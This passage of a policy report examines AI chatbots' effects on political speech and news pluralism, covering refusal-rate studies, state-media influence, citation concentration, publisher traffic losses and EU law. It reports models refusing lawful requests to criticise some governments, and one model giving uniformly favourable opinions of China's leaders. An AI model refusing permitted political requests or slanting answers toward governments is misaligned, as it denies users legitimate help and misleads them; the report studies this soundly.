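- GPT-5.2 refused 23% for permissive jurisdictions and 24% for restrictive ones.
- Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%.
- Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%.

A separate table on Taiwan contradicts some of these figures, apparently because six of its rows have the wrong model names. Google's cheaper model had no gap and its more capable one had a large one, so the way companies build these systems does not inevitably produce a gap.

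The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia and can't get help with a flyer. Its prompt doesn't quite test this, because the flyer request began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the country whose leader the flyer would criticise. A model normally receives the text of a request but not the user's location, so it could reasonably have treated the Thai request as coming from someone about to hand out flyers against the king in Thailand, where this is a crime. Refusing may still be paternalistic, but it's different from applying Thai law to Australians. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often. The test would be well worth repeating with the protest set in Brisbane.

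The Board's other questions also suggest that the models' responses reflected concern about safety more than sympathy with the governments. When it asked for yes-or-no opinions about the same targets, the models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive countries. When they answered, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but 57% of those responses mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for the permissive countries.

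Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and the study compares Meta's model with its competitors' models. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research, and the results are not favorable to Llama. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Associated Press asked several AI companies for their responses and got no immediate replies.

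### Training data, legal caution or state control?

The Board saw only the models' outputs, so it could not determine the cause. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence that training data is a cause. It shows that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because that result is a correlation, the paper adds a case study of China, in which commercial models gave more positive answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

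Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. If a state publishes large amounts of approved news in its own language, models trained on that language will absorb some of it, even if no one at the company or in the government planned this. The researchers ran these audits in 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed. Training data probably explains less of the Board's result, because the Board asked its questions in English, where those governments' media should have less influence.

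Legal caution would explain why Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Providers' terms commonly prohibit users from breaking local laws, and companies also fear regulators and bad publicity. Governments sometimes apply pressure directly. According to Mchangama's article for FIRE, Google restricted Gemini's answers about Narendra Modi for much of 2024 after the Indian government accused the company of breaking the law with an answer about him. Calvet-Bademunt notes in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* that many tech companies apply the same policies worldwide, so such pressure can also have effects abroad.

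Taiwan doesn't fit the legal explanation. It strongly protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 48% of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 8% for the other permissive jurisdictions. The model may have learned to treat the whole subject of Taiwan as sensitive, regardless of what the law there permits.

State control is the most likely cause of refusals by Chinese models, since China requires AI tools to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully account for it. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not prove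 that regulation caused the refusals.

Counting refusals can miss this kind of influence. In the Board's test, DeepSeek's models refused to criticise restrictive governments about as often as Llama did. But all 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave on China's leaders or institutions were favourable.

### Is a private company's refusal censorship?

AI companies' rules and refusals usually do not restrict lawful speech in the legal sense. Human rights treaties primarily bind states, and the UN's guiding principles on businesses' responsibility to respect human rights are not binding law. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept that AI companies' freedom of expression lets them decide what content they provide. FIRE has defended this freedom in a US lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, arguing that officials could dictate what chatbots produce if the Constitution did not protect AI output.

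This risk makes it hard to ask governments for a remedy. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement against AI companies that secretly distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvet-Bademunt's think tank, which has done more than most to document refusals, opposed the proposal, arguing that it violates the First Amendment.

Users can also switch chatbots. Judging by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's later results, by September 2025 someone whom Claude had refused could almost certainly get the same post from Grok, and probably from Llama or Mistral. This weakens the argument they could make in 2024, that people had few alternatives because all the major free chatbots had restrictive policies.

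Switching models is harder for people who use one through another company's product. An employee who drafts text in a company's writing tool may not know which model it uses, and can't replace it. A few companies supply the models for a very large number of these tools, so one company's policies can affect people who never agreed to them. Users also won't switch to avoid a slant they haven't noticed, which makes the findings on state media more troubling than most refusals.

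"Censorship" fits better when a company refuses a request because a government wants it to, as in the Modi case. The Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy". That term would be fair if government pressure explained the Board's results, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

For now, users depend mostly on the companies' own promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have publicly committed to free expression and a diversity of viewpoints, according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. Google has trained its models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and OpenAI has introduced "safe completions", which are meant to replace many refusals with safe answers. This should help users, but it will also make refusal counts less informative, because a model can withhold part of an answer without refusing.

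The companies' own figures also need to be interpreted carefully, because refusal rates depend so much on the questions asked. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier version. The rate was 5% for the think tank's prompts and 30% for the Board's requests about restrictive governments, and all three figures may be accurate.

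### Do users censor themselves?

People may also hold back from typing a prompt, for example because they think a provider could suspend their account or report the conversation to the authorities. The tests above can't detect this chilling effect because researchers sent most of the prompts by script, with no user deciding whether to send them.

AI companies' usage policies may discourage some lawful speech because they are vague enough that a cautious person could think a lawful question breaks them. Several providers let users appeal against a suspension, but Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that companies disclose little about government requests to remove content or suspend accounts, though Google did best. In a May 2025 poll for FIRE, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

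The poll measures concern, though, and people often keep using services that worry them. Researchers could get better evidence by telling some users, but not others, that staff may review their conversations or report them to the police, and then comparing how many lawful but sensitive questions each group asks.

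## Does AI narrow the range of news and views people receive?

A chatbot that answers every request can still harm media pluralism if it relies on a few outlets or keeps readers away from the publishers whose work it uses. The best evidence is on lost readers. In a randomised experiment, Google's AI summaries reduced clicks to other websites by almost 40%. AI systems also spread their citations less evenly across news outlets than the public spreads its visits. There is much less evidence on whether individuals get a narrower range of news than before.

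### How many people get news from AI?

About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The figure comes from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026). Use is higher among the youngest respondents (17%) than the oldest (5%), and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news.

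These figures exclude the AI summaries that search engines show to people who never chose to use AI. The main example is Google's AI Overviews, which often appear above the ordinary links. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tracked US users in early 2026 and found that Overviews appeared on about 42% of their Google searches. For now, these summaries probably affect publishers more than chatbots do.

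### Do AI systems rely on fewer outlets?

When a chatbot searches the web, it retrieves a few pages and writes its answer from them. If it keeps choosing the same outlets, others become less visible, even when they reported the story first.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares AI citations with web traffic in 76 countries. The comparison is based on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to measure how concentrated a market is. The HHI is the sum of the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. Four outlets with 25% each give an HHI of 2,500. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, the HHI is 5,200. A single outlet with the whole market gives 10,000.

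The table shows the HHI of each system's citations divided by the HHI of traffic, for the median country. The second column counts outlets with the same owner as one outlet.

| System | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries where citations are more concentrated than traffic (by outlet, of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 |
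| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 |

The systems also tend to favour the same outlets. The correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets is 0.65, compared with about 0.26 if popularity with readers were all the systems had in common. When one chatbot refuses a request, the user can often get an answer from another, but switching may do less to broaden their choice of news sources.

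Some of the concentration may be unavoidable, as Carragher acknowledges, because AI systems cite few sources per answer. Concentration also describes the whole market rather than what one person sees. If a chatbot gives everyone the same four newspapers, the market becomes more concentrated, but someone who used to read only one of them now gets more variety.

Language also affects which outlets AI systems cite. Outlets that publish in English get 62% of the citations in this data but only 40% of the traffic. The gap may reflect the data more than the AI systems, because Ahrefs, the search-data company that counted the citations, used mostly English questions. Carragher therefore also examined a set of real users' questions, about 40% of which were not in English. When people asked in their own country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media,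 compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference.

This fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that models are friendlier to some governments in those governments' own languages. But the state-controlled outlets got almost exactly the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets of similar size got a share only 0.61 times their share of traffic. One possible reason is that commercial publishers are more likely to block AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), whereas a state that wants to spread its message has no reason to. By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research cited in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

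Carragher also estimates that if all search traffic passed through AI Overviews and readers followed the citations, concentration in the US would rise by 33%, compared with 10% from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and the assumption that readers follow the citations is doubtful because few click on them.

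### Do readers still visit the publishers?

Agarwal and Sen provide the strongest evidence that AI summaries replace visits to websites. They recruited 1,065 people in the US to use a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the ordinary links up to fill the space. Another group saw Google as usual.

In an experiment on searches that triggered a Google AI Overview, people who saw the Overview clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, while people for whom a browser extension hid it clicked on 0.61. The two groups behaved alike on other searches, so the Overview almost certainly caused the difference. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8% and the increase in searches without any click at 34.5%. Links inside Overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks, since they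 produced only about 8% of all clicks. Visitors in the experiment didn't stay longer on websites when Overviews were shown, although Google has said that Overviews send websites higher-quality visits. People who saw no Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

The experiment covered all kinds of websites, but only on desktop computers. The effect on news may well be smaller, because Google turns Overviews off for some searches about breaking news. Overviews still appear for questions about a story's background, so explanatory journalism is probably more affected than live reporting.

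Most figures for news publishers come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for its clients' websites. Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visitors in July 2026 than in July 2025, a decline twice as steep as the year before. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because changes in Google's ranking and people's habits also affect traffic. PPC Land reports that the share of page views from search rose from 41% to 48% in Africa in the second quarter of 2026, but fell by five percentage points in each of Southern Europe, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

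Publishers' total traffic has fallen much less than their search traffic. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, a drop that Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) describes as normal after an election year. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct visits and clicks within publishers' own sites have grown.

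*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) presents Similarweb data showing a steeper fall. US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But there was a presidential election in November 2024, so some of that drop would have happened anyway.

Readers' own accounts of how often they click through to sources are less reliable. In a Reuters Institute survey, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Most respondents don't use chatbots for news, however, and the 4% is nearly half of those who do. People may well overstate how often they click. A Pew Research Center study of 900 Google users in 2025 found that they clicked on a source cited in an AI summary only about 1% of the time.

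The differences between publishers matter more for pluralism than the total fall in search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for mid-sized ones and 22% for those with over 100,000 daily page views, according to Search Engine Journal's *Search Referral Traffic Down 60% For Small Publishers, Data Shows*. *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far* (Southern, 2026) reports that the French newspaper had seen no drop in its audience, but AI Overviews had launched in France only seven weeks earlier. Unlike a local site that lives on advertising, Le Monde also has an app and a growing number of subscribers to rely on.

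The claim that lost search traffic will lead to fewer independent outlets is still mostly a prediction. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, argues that generative search deprives websites of the visitors who bring in advertising, subscriptions and donations, and so threatens independent voices in particular. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require data on closures and newsroom budgets. The 280 media executives whom the Reuters Institute surveyed for its 2026 predictions expected search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Chartbeat has since measured almost as large a fall over a single year, though part of that year had already passed when the executives answered.

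### How accurately do chatbots report the news?

Readers who don't visit the publisher's site depend on the chatbot to report the publisher's work correctly. If the chatbot invents a quotation or credits a story to the wrong outlet, readers are less able to tell sources apart, and the outlet may be blamed for the error.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants' answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 public-service media organisations in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked whether each answer was accurate, supported its claims with the sources it cited, separated fact from opinion and gave enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the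 answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter a problem today. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. The test questions also asked the chatbots to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which gave them an extra way to fail. The journalists who judged the answers worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for the public's attention, although they were also well placed to notice when a chatbot misreported their own stories.

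Chatbots may handle news from small outlets less well than news from large ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots for 14 days with questions drawn from six BBC regional services, each in a different language. It describes the BBC as a best case because search engines index it well, and predicts worse performance on sources that are harder to find.

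Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, according to the Reuters Institute. The figure is 44% among people who use chatbots, so those most exposed to any errors are the least likely to suspect them.

### Do models give everyone similar answers?

Even a perfectly accurate chatbot could reduce the variety of views in circulation if it gave millions of people much the same answer to questions with many good answers. The first draft of the Code listed a closely related harm, the "homogenisation" of knowledge.

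In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. The models came from different companies, and the researchers used settings that make answers more random. Across a larger set of open questions, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, on a measure that compares the meaning of texts.

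This is good evidence that changing models does not guarantee a different answer, but weaker evidence about politics or news, where models may give similar answers because those answers are correct, as with the date of an election. Users can also ask for the other side of an argument, and most of the models tested for refusals would provide it. The concern is mainly about people who accept the first answer, and measuring the effect on them would require following their opinions over time.

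### Could AI widen access to news?

People who use chatbots for news describe benefits that conventional news sites rarely offer. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of them had asked a follow-up question and 30% had used a chatbot to make news easier to understand. Their reasons for using chatbots included combining stories from different outlets (35%) and translating news into their preferred language (33%), both of which could expose people to sources they would not otherwise read. In Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, people were especially likely to use chatbots to check whether a source is reliable.

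There is less support so far for the hope that simple summaries will reach people who avoid the news. Weekly use is 19% among people extremely interested in news and 7% among those not very interested, so chatbots mostly serve people who already follow it closely. The survey also relies on what people say they do, and it doesn't measure whether they learn more or see more points of view.

Licensing could help publishers replace lost income, but the known deals favour large companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Agarwal and Sen warn that smaller publishers lack the bargaining power to get such terms, so licensing might concentrate money and visibility among outlets that are already powerful. A licence fee also does not give a publisher the direct contact with readers that turns some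 of them into subscribers.

### Which EU rules reach the problem?

The DSA comes closest, because it expressly mentions media pluralism. It applies to Google Search, which includes AI Overviews, so Google has to consider how these affect the supply of news. The same duty applies to a standalone chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for designation. In late 2025 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

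The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, is the EU's main law on media pluralism, but it offers little protection against AI narrowing the range of news and views people receive. It requires member states to assess how media mergers would affect pluralism, but an AI system can shift attention towards a few outlets without a merger. The Act also requires very large platforms to give media outlets notice and a chance to reply before restricting their content. That rule applies to content that outlets publish on a platform and doesn't govern which sources a chatbot cites.

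Competition law has produced the most activity. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's AI features in search, which could end in binding changes or fines of up to 10% of its global annual revenue. The investigation was still open on 29 October 2026, when five French publisher groups submitted a complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The groups' public statement contains no traffic figures, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026). French newspapers had already complained to their national competition authority in August, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). They want Google to pay for the summaries, Stanciuc reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026).

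The Commission has already found, in a separate case under the Digital Markets Act, that Google Search ranks Google's own services, such as flight and hotel search, more favourably than it should (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026). That finding does not cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026).

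Google's main concession so far is an opt-out that, since June 2026, has let publishers anywhere keep their content out of its AI search features without losing their place in the ordinary results. Google announced this on the day the UK ordered it to offer such a choice. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July about whether they would use the opt-out. A publisher that opts out disappears from the part of the page that people see first, and Google can still write its AI summary from a competitor's article. Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out would bring many readers back, since the summary reduces clicks to all websites, including those it doesn't use.

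All these competition cases concern Google's search engine, so they don't cover ChatGPT or other standalone chatbots. They also serve a different purpose from media law. If Google agreed to pay the largest publishers, that might settle a competition complaint without helping small publishers, which have lost the most search traffic.
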